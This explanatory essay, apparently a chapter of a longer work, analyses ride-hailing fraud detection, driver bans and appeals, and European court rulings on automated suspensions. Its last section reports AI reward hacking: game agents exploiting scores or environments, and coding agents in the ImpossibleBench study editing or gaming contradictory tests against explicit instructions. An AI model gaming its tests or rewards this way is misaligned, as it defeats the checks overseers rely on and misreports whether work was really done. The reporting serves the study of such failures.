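A platform that judges trips one at a time can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. A driver who books a ride from a second phone produces an ordinary record, with a request, a route and a payment. The evidence is in other records, which may show that the same two accounts were also matched yesterday, or that six riders pay with one card. For the same reason, someone who checks AI agents' actions one agent at a time could miss agents working together.

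Grab explained in 2022 that fraudsters keep costs down by sharing phones, Wi-Fi routers, identities and delivery addresses, which links their accounts. To find such links, platforms build a graph, a network of points (nodes) connected by lines. A node can be an account, and a line can mean that two accounts share a phone or have taken a trip together.

One way to search the graph is to look for small groups with unusually many lines between them. For a group of accounts $S$, the density is

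$$g(S) = \frac{f(S)}{|S|},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of accounts and $f(S)$ is the number of trips between them, or a total that gives suspicious trips and accounts more weight. An honest driver who takes 10 different riders in a day forms a group of 11 accounts with 10 trips, so the density is about 0.9. Now suppose five drivers control five rider accounts, and each rider takes one trip with each driver. That makes 25 trips among 10 accounts, a density of 2.5. No driver has made more than five trips or met the same rider twice, as the handbook from the Taobao shops advised, but the group still stands out. To look like the honest driver, they would need a new rider account for every trip.

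Software can find dense groups by repeatedly removing the account with the weakest links and recording the densest group left after any removal. With the simpler measures of density, that group is always at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph.

Grab's investigators also check the graph when a blocked passenger appeals. Grab's *Graph Networks* describes one passenger the company unblocked because the account had no suspicious links, and another it kept blocked because the account belonged to a dense group that shared phones.

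### Uber's relational graph model

Counting lines treats a shared phone and a shared Wi-Fi router alike unless someone sets their weights in advance. In *Fraud Detection*, Molino, Yang and Hu (2021) tested a model that learns these weights from past fraud. They were looking for people who take fake trips with stolen credit cards. The driver gets paid, the cardholder disputes the charge, and the bank refunds it (a chargeback).

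The nodes in their graph are drivers and riders, and the links are information that two users share. The article doesn't name the types of link, perhaps to avoid helping fraudsters. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing the user. Some information links too many people to be useful. If 1,000 users connected to the same airport Wi-Fi, that network would link almost 500,000 pairs of users. Uber left out information shared this widely, but kept the number of connections as part of each user's description.

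The model then updates each user's numbers with those of the user's neighbours in the graph. The method comes from Schlichtkrull, Kipf and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One round of it is

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_0 h_i^{(l)} + \sum_r \sum_{j \in N_i^r} \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} W_r h_j^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is user $i$'s list of numbers after $l$ rounds, and $N_i^r$ is the set of user $i$'s neighbours through links of type $r$. The weights $W_r$ control how much links of type $r$ matter, and $W_0$ does the same for the user's own numbers. If $c_{i,r}$ is the number of neighbours of that type, dividing by it gives an average. ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

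Suppose each user has one number, a suspicion score, and the weights are 1 for the user's own score, 0.8 for a shared phone and 0.1 for shared Wi-Fi. A rider with a score of 0.2 shares a phone with users who average 0.8, and Wi-Fi with users who average 0.2. The rider's new score is 0.2 + 0.64 + 0.02 = 0.86. If the two averages were swapped, so that the suspicious users shared the Wi-Fi and not the phone, the new score would be 0.44.

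A second round brings in the neighbours' neighbours, so someone two steps away from a fraudster can also get a higher score. Grab, which uses the same kind of model, recommends fewer than three rounds, because with many rounds all the accounts start to look alike.

Uber's model outputs two fraud scores for each user, one as a driver and one as a rider. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference between these scores and a label that records whether the user had a chargeback in a certain period.

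Molino and colleagues trained the model on four months of data and tested it on the following six weeks. This matches real use, where a platform has to predict future fraud from past fraud. They then added the two scores to the roughly 200 inputs in Uber's existing model, where they ranked 4th and 39th in importance. Precision, the share of flagged users who were fraudulent, improved by 15 percent with a minimal increase in false positives.

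A 15 percent rise in precision with no more false flags would be a substantial gain. Suppose the old model flagged 100 users, 60 of them correctly. If precision rises to 69 percent and false flags stay at 40, the new model must correctly flag about 89 users. But the article doesn't give the original precision, or the share of all fraud that either model caught. It also says Uber did not use the graph model in production.

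Using chargebacks as the label creates a larger problem for anyone who wants to catch bonus fraud. When a nurse in China paid for a fake trip with her own money, nobody disputed the charge. Drivers in Southeast Asia who pretended to complete cash rides didn't use a card at all. In the training data, all of them would count as honest users. The same graph could still help find them, but it would need different labels.

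### Rules, loss spikes and unusual accounts

Rules are much simpler than graph models and can act within milliseconds. *Mastermind* (Diao and Geracioti, 2017) describes the software Uber built to run them. A rule might reject a request if the account is less than a day old and five other accounts have used the same phone. An analyst could write a rule, test it on real requests without affecting anyone, and start using it within minutes. The software could run 300 complicated rules in 30 milliseconds. Depending on the risk, it might slow down a user's requests or ban the user.

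Uber also used machine learning, and its rules could refer to a model's scores. But fraudsters acted faster than the company could train a new model, and its small team couldn't build one for each of about two dozen events, such as logging in or requesting a ride. Rules also have a limit, because they can't catch a type of fraud the company hasn't thought of, and it usually discovers a new type only after losing money to it.

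Uber's *Project RADAR* (2022) describes software meant to detect fraud sooner by looking for sudden rises in unpaid trips and chargebacks. These rises are hard to spot early because customers may dispute a charge weeks after the trip and some late payments eventually arrive. The software forecasts normal losses for each part of the business and looks for large departures from the forecast. It then estimates what the total loss will be once all payments and disputes are in. For example, if losses usually triple after the second day, a $5,000 loss on that day suggests a final loss of $15,000.

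When the expected loss is large enough, analysts investigate. RADAR also searches the fraudulent orders for shared combinations of features and drafts rules to block orders that match. It discards combinations that would block many good trips, and analysts review the remaining rules before Uber uses them. The rules usually stay in place only until a more general rule or model covers the same pattern.

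RADAR can catch a new kind of fraud, but only if it leads to unpaid trips or chargebacks. A fake trip with a paid fare causes neither, even if Uber loses money on the bonus.

Anomaly detection looks for accounts that behave unlike the rest, so it doesn't need a loss or a label. *Risk Entity Watch* (Settles, Zelvenskiy and Noru, 2023) describes Uber's system, which examines drivers, riders and payment methods over periods such as 6 hours, 7 days or 30 days. To explain a flag, the system sorts everyone's values for each feature into ranges and finds the ranges that contain the flagged account and few others. If almost every driver completes fewer than 30 trips a day and one completes 90, the number of trips explains the flag. A human reviewer then decides whether the account is fraudulent or merely unusual.

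Many honest people behave unusually. Settles and colleagues point out that the distance traveled in a year can vary by a factor of a thousand between riders, so Uber has to compare each account with its own history as well as with other accounts.

Grab developed a graph version called GraphBEAN and presented it at a conference in 2023. The company first used it on food and grocery orders, with customers and merchants as the nodes. The model compresses the graph into a shorter description and then tries to rebuild the original. Common behaviour is easy to rebuild, so a large error suggests something rare. GraphBEAN scores individual orders as well as accounts. Experts review what it finds, but Grab can also combine the score with other evidence to block a transaction or a discount automatically.

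This works only if fraud is rare. If a third of trips in a city were fake, as some newspapers believed was happening with Uber in China, the model would probably learn to reconstruct fake trips too.

### How late each method is

Even a method that finds the right accounts may find them too late. *Spade* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied this delay using Grab's records of purchases from shops. A search for dense groups took 28 seconds on a graph with 6 million accounts and 25 million transactions. In one case, a customer began colluding with a merchant a second after a search had started. The next search found the customer about a minute later, after 720 more suspect transactions.

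The Spade system keeps the order in which it removed accounts in its last search and changes only the part that a new transaction affects, so it doesn't have to start again each time. It processes suspicious transactions immediately and harmless ones later in batches. In tests on past data, Spade could have prevented 88 percent of suspect transactions using the simplest measure of density.

Delays returned with larger graphs. Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested graphs with billions of links in *Dupin*. Older methods that searched the whole graph could take more than 1,000 seconds, and the prevention rate fell to 45 percent. A faster method that removes many accounts at a time raised the rate to 94.5 percent.

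These percentages count every suspect transaction after detection as prevented. If a fraudster makes 100 transactions and the software finds the account after 12, the prevention rate is 88 percent. But a banned fraudster may carry on with a new account, and the calculation leaves that out. A minute's delay matters less for rides than for purchases, because a fake trip usually has to last several minutes to look real.

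| Method | What it can catch | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Patterns that someone already knows | Within milliseconds, once the rule exists |
| Search for dense groups | Small groups with many transactions among themselves | From under a second to many minutes after the pattern appears |
| Uber's graph model | Users whose links resemble those of past fraudsters | After the next round of scoring, using labels that may be weeks old |
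| Anomaly detection | Rare behaviour, including new frauds | After enough activity to stand out, and often after human review |
| Project RADAR | Sudden rises in unpaid trips and chargebacks | After the first losses, but before all the disputes arrive |

### PromoGuardian and the state of the research

*PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2025) reports a larger test of graph methods, done with the online shopping business of Meituan, a Chinese company. Meituan pays local dealers extra for sales of certain products, and some dealers got friends, relatives or strangers to place orders to collect the money. Other groups bought discounted milk, beer and cooking oil in bulk to resell, using many people's accounts to get round the purchase limit.

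Collusion on Meituan is harder to detect than fake trips between two phones, because the buyers are real people and the orders are real purchases. In the cases Meituan already knew about, 82 percent of the participants had also shopped normally in the past month.

PromoGuardian links customers who buy the same product on the same day and share something else, such as a location, a dealer, a coupon or a group chat. The link is stronger if this happens often. The model starts with identical numbers for every customer, so it relies on the links rather than on spending patterns that change with each promotion. It first picks out the most unusual accounts, then adds others strongly linked to them.

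The researchers' two-week dataset covered 5.7 million customers. Meituan had labelled 1.68 percent as fraudulent and 7.12 percent as normal, and the other 91 percent had no label. When the model flagged unlabelled customers, Meituan's staff checked a sample of 100 groups, and the researchers used the results to estimate the rest. They estimated precision at 91 percent and recall, the share of fraudsters found, at 70 percent. An older method that searches for dense groups had 47 percent precision and 48 percent recall, partly because it flagged popular products and honest dealers with many customers.

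Meituan then used PromoGuardian for a week in November 2024. Each day, it flagged about 37,500 accounts and blocked 73,000 transactions, which Li and colleagues estimate saved $27,945. Its 93 percent precision was only the share of flagged accounts that Meituan's own risk rules also classified as risky. Nobody could calculate recall because the total amount of fraud was unknown.

The savings are also hard to reconcile with Meituan's estimate that this kind of fraud cost it about $10 million a year. At $27,945 a day, PromoGuardian alone would save $10.2 million a year. Either that week was unusual, the savings were overestimated, or Meituan had been losing more than it knew.

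About 85 percent of the known fraudsters that PromoGuardian missed belonged to groups of fewer than ten people. The largest group it missed had 26 members, who split up among five shops and kept changing partners. Meituan's existing model had caught people like these by looking at what they bought, so the two methods work better together.

Ride-hailing still has no comparable published test. In their December 2025 survey, Hewageegana and colleagues found no research papers that directly applied graph neural networks, the family of models that includes Uber's, to ride-hailing fraud. Uber described its work in a company article. The three models that Hewageegana and colleagues compare in detail were tested on credit card payments, Amazon and Yelp reviews, and accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo. They favour the one tested on reviews, because it combines local and wider patterns and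 copes better with fraudsters who imitate honest users. That is a reason to try it on trips, although review fraud differs from ride-hailing fraud in that it doesn't require people to drive or share a bonus.

The survey also found no studies of a fraud that is common in Sri Lanka, in which the driver offers the passenger a lower price to finish the trip outside the app. Both save money at the platform's expense. Detecting this is a different problem from detecting fake trips, because the driver and passenger are hiding a real one.

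### What the labels leave out

*Deep Fraud Detection on Non-attributed Graph* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2021) points out that labels are scarce in this field partly because new frauds keep appearing. Grab had labels for only a few percent of the accounts in its graph. A small random sample might be enough to train a good model, but fraud labels aren't random because they record only the fraud that somebody caught.

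Suppose 1,000 accounts in a city are colluding, and 400 of them share phones. Analysts mostly look for shared phones, so they catch 300 of those 400 accounts and only 30 of the other 600. A model trained on these cases finds 90 percent of the colluding accounts that share phones and 5 percent of those that don't. That is 39 percent of all colluding accounts, but a test on the 330 known cases would put the figure at 82 percent, because 300 of those cases share phones.

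To find the mistake, the platform would have to investigate some accounts at random, including ones that no rule or model flagged. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. Random investigations are expensive when fraud is rare, and they mean questioning many honest people.

Grab acknowledged that its labels might be heavily biased. It also reported that its graph model separated fraudulent and genuine passengers almost perfectly among the labelled accounts, but this is little evidence that the model would detect fraud that Grab had never caught.

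Most of these results come from the companies or from researchers working with them, and outsiders can't check figures such as Uber's 15 percent. But Li and colleagues published their code and an anonymised dataset, so other researchers can test competing methods on the same customers, though they still have to rely on Meituan's labels.

### How fraudsters adapt

Most of Uber's rules worked for several weeks, according to Diao and Geracioti. Fraudsters then changed their behaviour, and a growing share of the people the rules caught were honest. The American delivery company DoorDash had the same problem more recently. *Fighting Fraud at Scale* (Jiang and Upadhyaya, 2026) recalls that even small changes to its rules used to take days, and fraudsters had often adapted before a new rule took effect. DoorDash can now introduce a new rule in minutes, after testing it on live orders without acting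 on the results.

Fraudsters can also hire experts. In 2016, a data scientist at Uber described advertisements in China from fraudsters who wanted to recruit their own data scientists and engineers. Others used cheaper methods, such as attaching phones with real driver accounts to their dogs and walking them, or putting the phones on trains, so that the location data would show real movement.

Some ways of evading detection cost fraudsters much more than others. A fraudster can avoid a rule against 20 trips a day by stopping at 19. Avoiding a graph search may require more phones, cards and people, and each person wants a share of the money. Li and colleagues expect fraudsters to split into smaller groups to escape PromoGuardian, but this would raise the fraudsters' costs, and large groups would still find it hard to hide every link.

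A detector can therefore deter fraud without catching all of it. Let $\pi$ be the profit from a fake trip and $K$ the cost of replacing whatever the platform bans. Fraud loses money if the ban comes before the fraudster has made

$$\frac{K}{\pi}$$

trips. In China in 2015, one fake trip could pay for ten new driver accounts, so banning the account was almost useless, however quickly Uber did it. But a faker's 2,500-yuan phone took 31 trips to pay for itself, which would have given Uber much more time to recognise and ban the phone.

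Smaller bonuses would have given the company even more time. At 20 yuan a trip, it would have taken 125 trips to cover the cost of the same phone.

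## Withheld pay, bans and drivers wrongly accused

A platform often has to act on suspected fraud before it can be sure, because it may never get the money back if it waits. This means it will sometimes punish an honest driver.

Uber's fraud policy for Seattle, which covers both trips and deliveries, lets the company hold earnings that it links to suspected fraud and later reduce them. This is a clawback, which means taking back or withholding money already credited for activity later judged fraudulent. Uber can also restrict the offers a worker receives, suspend the worker's account while it investigates, or close it. A worker who also rides with Uber can lose the rider account too.

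A worker who thinks Uber has made a mistake can appeal to its support team, so the company that makes the accusation and keeps the money also decides the appeal. The review typically takes up to seven business days, and Uber doesn't reconsider its final decision.

Uber may suspend drivers for fraud before telling them, according to its *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides for Minnesota. This makes some sense against professional cheats, who could use a warning to withdraw their money. But honest drivers get no chance to explain before they lose work.

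### When a penalty deters cheating

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice between expected gains and expected penalties. Suppose cheating gains $g$, the platform catches it with probability $p$, and a cheat who is caught forfeits $g$ and loses a further $L$. The penalty deters cheating when

$$(1-p)g < pL.$$

Equivalently, $p$ must be greater than $g/(g+L)$, so the platform has to catch cheats more often when they have less to lose from being caught.

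The profit from a fake trip depends heavily on when the platform pays. In the Chinese example, Uber paid the driver 111 yuan, of which 40 went to the nurse, leaving a profit of 71 yuan. If Uber paid before closing the account, the driver kept the 71 yuan and spent 7 on a new account, and so made 64 yuan even if Uber caught every fake trip.

Now suppose Uber holds the 111 yuan until it has checked the trip. A driver who is caught receives none of it and has already paid the nurse 40 yuan. This raises $L$ from 7 yuan to 47, so Uber can deter the trip by catching 60 percent of fakes.

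A longer hold puts more of the driver's money at risk. If Uber catches the eleventh fake trip and traces ten earlier ones that it hasn't yet paid for, the driver loses another 1,110 yuan. A 6 percent chance of detection is then enough to make the eleventh trip lose money on average.

| What Uber does when it catches a fake trip | Further loss, $L$ | Detection rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
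| Closes the account after paying | 7 yuan, and the cheat keeps the gain | No rate is high enough |
| Withholds the pay and closes the account | 47 yuan | 60% |
| Also withholds pay for ten earlier fake trips | 1,157 yuan | 6% |
| Withholds pay for one trip, closes the account and blocks a 2,500-yuan phone | 2,547 yuan | 3% |

The condition assumes that cheats know their chances and care only about the average result. Drivers who underestimate the risk will cheat anyway. Holding pay also makes honest drivers wait longer for their money if the platform checks trips before paying.

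A ban can do far more harm to an honest driver than to a professional cheat, because the cheat can buy another account and a driver who wants to work legally can't. In London, one driver also lost his licence after Uber reported his dismissal to the transport regulator as a matter of routine. A court ordered the regulator to restore it, according to *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers* by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which had supported the drivers.

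The regulator, Transport for London, later stopped automatically revoking licences when facial recognition or location checks suggested that a driver had shared an account. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* credits the change to research and lawsuits by Worker Info Exchange, a group the Fund finances.

### Why most flagged trips can be honest

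Even if a fraud detector correctly clears almost every honest trip, most of the drivers it accuses may be honest. Suppose it catches 90 percent of fake trips and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. How many of the flagged trips are honest then depends on the base rate, the share of all trips that are fake.

| Among 1 million trips | 3% are fake | 0.5% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake trips | 30,000 | 5,000 |
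| Fake trips flagged | 27,000 | 4,500 |
| Honest trips flagged | 9,700 | 9,950 |
| Share of flagged trips that are honest | 26% | 69% |

If $b$ is the share of trips that are fake, $d$ the share of fakes that the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest trips that it flags, the honest share of flagged trips is

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+db}.$$

The two rates in the table are the level of fraud Uber reported in China in 2015 and the level it was aiming for. Reaching that target would have made each flag from this detector much less reliable, because there would have been fewer fake trips to catch but just as many honest trips to misjudge. A rule that suspends a driver after one flag might therefore be tolerable when a platform introduces it but become unfair as fraud falls. The same can happen with an automatic penalty in AI training.

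If false flags happened at random, an honest driver would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one in 100 trips. In practice, they would probably fall repeatedly on the same drivers, such as those who share a phone with a relative.

The share of trips that are fake can determine whether a flag alone meets a legal standard of evidence. A Seattle law protecting app-based workers (Seattle City Council, 2023) requires companies to provide notice, records and human review when they deactivate a worker, or remove the worker's access to the app. From June 2027, the city can also enforce a requirement that the company show a violation was more likely than not, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards. In the example, a flag alone would meet that standard when 3 percent of trips are fake, because it would be right 74 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent, it would be right only 31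 percent of the time, so the company would need more evidence.

The law covers delivery apps such as Uber Eats but not Uber's ride-hailing business. Uber and Instacart asked the courts to block the law while they challenged it. A lower court refused, and an appeals court upheld that decision, Courthouse News reported.

A company can get more evidence by having a person review each flagged trip. Suppose reviewers confirm 95 percent of the real frauds and clear 90 percent of the honest trips. At a 0.5 percent fraud rate, they would mark 4,275 fake trips and 995 honest ones as fraud, so the honest share of punished trips would fall from 69 percent to 19 percent. But reviewing all 14,450 flagged trips at ten minutes each would take about 2,400 hours. A company could save most of that time by letting reviewers approve every flag, but the honest share would then stay at 69 percent.

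### Holding pay or stopping work

The harm to a wrongly accused driver also depends on whether the company suspends the driver during the review or only withholds pay for the flagged trip. Suppose an honest driver makes $150 a day, the average flagged trip pays $15, and each review takes seven working days. A suspension costs the driver $1,050 in lost earnings, while a hold delays a $15 payment.

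If the 9,950 mistaken flags all fell on different drivers, suspensions would cost those drivers $10.4 million in total, to stop people who had made 4,500 fake trips. Holds would delay about $150,000, which the platform would release after the reviews. Holding pay therefore hurts cheats who have already paid for a fake trip, and it harms honest drivers much less than suspension does. Suspension also does little to a cheat who has spare accounts.

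A suspension is still useful when the platform can't hold enough money to make further fraud unprofitable. If drivers collect cash from passengers or can withdraw their earnings within hours, the platform may have little left to hold. Even a short delay in pay can be hard on a driver who needs the money for petrol.

### What appeals can correct

Platforms have less reason to avoid false accusations when drivers bear the cost. *FareShare* (2025) describes an attempt to change this with a tool that estimates the wages drivers lose through wrongful deactivation. Some American states now require companies to compensate these drivers based on their past earnings. The designers built the tool with the largest union for ride-hailing drivers in Washington State, and they report 178 account signups in three months.

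But appeals often exclude the accusations that software is most likely to have made. In 2023, Uber and Washington State agreed on an appeals process for drivers who lose access for three days or more. It doesn't cover fraud, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*. A driver accused of fraud because their phone reported the wrong location could therefore have fewer rights than one Uber removed for low ratings.

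In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild said it had got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year, or 90 percent of the cases opened. But in a survey by the legal group AALDEF, 95 percent of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed said their appeal hadn't worked, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*. These figures don't show how often fraud accusations are wrong.

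The two figures may partly describe different problems. A guild spokesperson said in Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* that drivers often lose access over late vehicle inspections or missing paperwork, and get it back once they fix the problem. Producing a missing document is much easier than proving that a trip was real without knowing why the platform thinks it was fake.

Uber says drivers can now see reports about them in the app and respond before Uber deactivates their accounts. Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat* describes a feature for recording audio and video during trips. Recordings should help a driver answer a passenger's complaint, but they help less when the accusation comes from software, unless Uber also tells the driver what the software found.

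### The first Amsterdam judgments

Drivers have sued over this in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They brought their claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. With some exceptions, its Article 22 prohibits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

In the main case, Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers. It accused them of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of altering the app to identify expensive rides before accepting them (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*). Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud. Specialist staff then investigated, it said, and two of them had to agree before the company closed an account.

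In March 2021, the district court accepted this explanation and ruled that people had made the decisions. The drivers had not contested Uber's description, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). But the court ordered Uber to give two of the drivers access to data it had used against them.

A related judgment that month concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose software deducted money from drivers when it classified a ride as invalid. The court found that these deductions affected drivers significantly, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and how it used them. Automatic deductions can therefore fall under the law on automated decisions even if the platform leaves the driver's account open.

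Uber lost another case in a judgment made public on April 14, 2021. The court annulled Uber's automated decisions and ordered the company to restore the drivers' accounts within a week, UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. But this was a default judgment, because Uber had not appeared in court. Uber said it had only just learned of the case and would contest the judgment, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

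Uber won one case because the drivers didn't dispute its account of human review, and lost the other because the company didn't turn up. Neither result showed how carefully its staff checked the software's fraud flags.

### What counts as human review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this more closely in a ruling on April 4, 2023. Uber said its software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and staff had to consider other facts before confirming a case. But for three of the four drivers, Uber didn't explain how staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. The court therefore found that Uber had relied solely on automated processing in those cases, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

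The court said the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer. The staff who did the review worked in Krakow, and Uber had not made their qualifications or knowledge clear, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

Uber had interviewed the other driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that a person had really taken part in that decision. An interview can produce evidence that the software doesn't have, such as an explanation for a strange route. Two employees who look only at the same flag may repeat its mistake, even if the rules require both to agree.

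*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under European guidance, a reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision. A useful test would be how often reviewers change decisions. In the example with 0.5 percent fraud, careful reviewers should clear around two-thirds of flagged trips. If they clear almost none, either the detector is much better than the one in the example or the reviewers are approving its mistakes.

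Uber replied that it was disappointed the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review". It also said the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. The court had ruled on how Uber made and explained its decisions, so the drivers' victory doesn't prove they hadn't cheated.

### Explaining a ban without helping cheats

Uber had also refused to explain its decisions fully because the information was a trade secret and could help people evade its fraud checks. This is a reasonable concern, but the court ruled that it didn't justify withholding everything. Uber had to tell drivers which factors it had considered and, in general terms, how much weight it gave them.

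Some explanations help cheats much less than others. If Uber tells a driver that the account shared a phone with five riders, an honest driver can explain that a relative borrowed the phone, but a cheat still has to buy more phones to avoid the same flag. A precise limit on trips is easier to evade, so Uber has a better reason to keep it secret.

Under the ruling, drivers have this right to an explanation only when a decision is fully automated, a limit Metikoš criticises. A company that adds a real reviewer may therefore owe the driver less information, even if software supplied most of the evidence.

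In October 2023, the district court found that Uber still hadn't given two drivers the explanation it owed them. Uber had mostly provided more information about its human review, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The penalties had reached €584,000 and would grow by €4,000 a day. The judge refused to cap them, reasoning that they could give Uber enough incentive to comply.

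The court found that Uber had explained a third driver's dismissal well enough, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

### The 2026 fine for automatic suspensions

In a separate case, a human rights group complained on behalf of French drivers to CNIL, the French data protection regulator, in 2020. The Dutch regulator investigated because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824.99 million.

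The Dutch regulator found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud. Uber had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently removed them if their ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and said that the violations had since stopped.

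Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included needless detours and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Both are easy to misjudge from trip data. A driver may take a longer route because a road is closed, or cancel because the car has broken down.

Sources give different dates for the incidents. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives 2020 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives 2018 to 2022, and is the better source because the board brings together Europe's data protection regulators.

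Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent bans. But The Next Web also reports that Uber told another news outlet it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. Uber also said the regulator had examined policies the company dropped years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

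Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, since only 126 in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total either, so the number of honest drivers who lost work is unknown.

The regulator based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at a little under half the legal maximum, which is 4 percent of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion. The European Commission has proposed a change to Article 22 that would make automated decisions easier to justify.

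Uber has appealed, and the courts had not reached a final decision when the European Data Protection Board described the case on October 8, 2026. They may have to decide whether software ever banned drivers permanently. Even if Uber wins that argument, it will still have to defend the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber has described these as brief but has not denied that they were automatic.

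## AI agents that game their training rewards and tests

AI developers also use software to catch cheating and penalize it automatically. A penalty in training changes the model itself, so it can produce a model that still cheats but is harder to catch.

### A boat race and a battle

Video games provide well-known examples of both kinds of reward hacking, which exploit either a faulty reward or a faulty environment.

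In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but they also get points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to play it, using the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, knocking them over each time they came back. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more than human players on average, as Dharna and colleagues recount.

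The agent did hit every target, so a check for false entries would have found nothing. Drivers who filled a Quest with short trips did much the same. Rewarding only the boat's finishing position would mean that circling earned nothing.

But rewarding only the final goal can be useless for training. In the dungeon game NetHack, agents win so rarely that a reward for winning would give the training software almost nothing to reinforce. Researchers therefore often reward the game's score, which also goes up for smaller achievements such as killing monsters. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of trying to win.

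The example of a faulty environment comes from StarCraft II, a war game. Researchers trained teams of agents to win small battles, and the rewards rose as they had hoped. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents had learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and played well enough to win.

The researchers wanted to reward winning, so they left the reward unchanged and changed the boundary to prevent the built-in player from taking over. Dharna and colleagues say they would have put this case in the other category if the researchers had instead added a penalty for leaving. The category therefore depends partly on which fix the designer chooses.

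A designer can't assume that a reward is safe because earlier agents failed to game it. In another NetHack experiment, agents had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Researchers were surprised when a new agent appeared to succeed 40 percent of the time. It had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate that nearby monsters kept changing appearance. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the reward program recorded a success, a trick that weaker agents had never found.

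### Tests that contradict the instructions

Cheating is harder to measure on ordinary programming tasks, because somebody has to read each program that passes the tests to find out whether it is honest work or a trick like the three lines of postage code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving agents tasks that nobody can pass honestly.

In one example, the agent must write a program that checks whether a number is prime. The instructions are ordinary, but one of the tests passes only if the program classifies 7 as not prime. A program that follows the instructions fails that test, so an agent can pass the task only by cheating. The share of tasks that an agent passes is therefore its cheating rate, and the best possible score is zero.

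The researchers altered the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A conflicting change keeps the correct answer and adds a second test that requires a different one. They applied both changes to two existing collections of tasks: LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects with many files.

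A language model wrote the changes, and some of them didn't work. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any altered task that could still be passed with the original repair or without any repair. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones.

The agents could read and edit the test files and had up to 10 submissions. They were told to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more. Anthropic's models were a partial exception, since the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

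These models are more than a year old, so their cheating rates are out of date. But Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the rate changed when they kept the model the same and altered the conditions. All the results below are for conflicting tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
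| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

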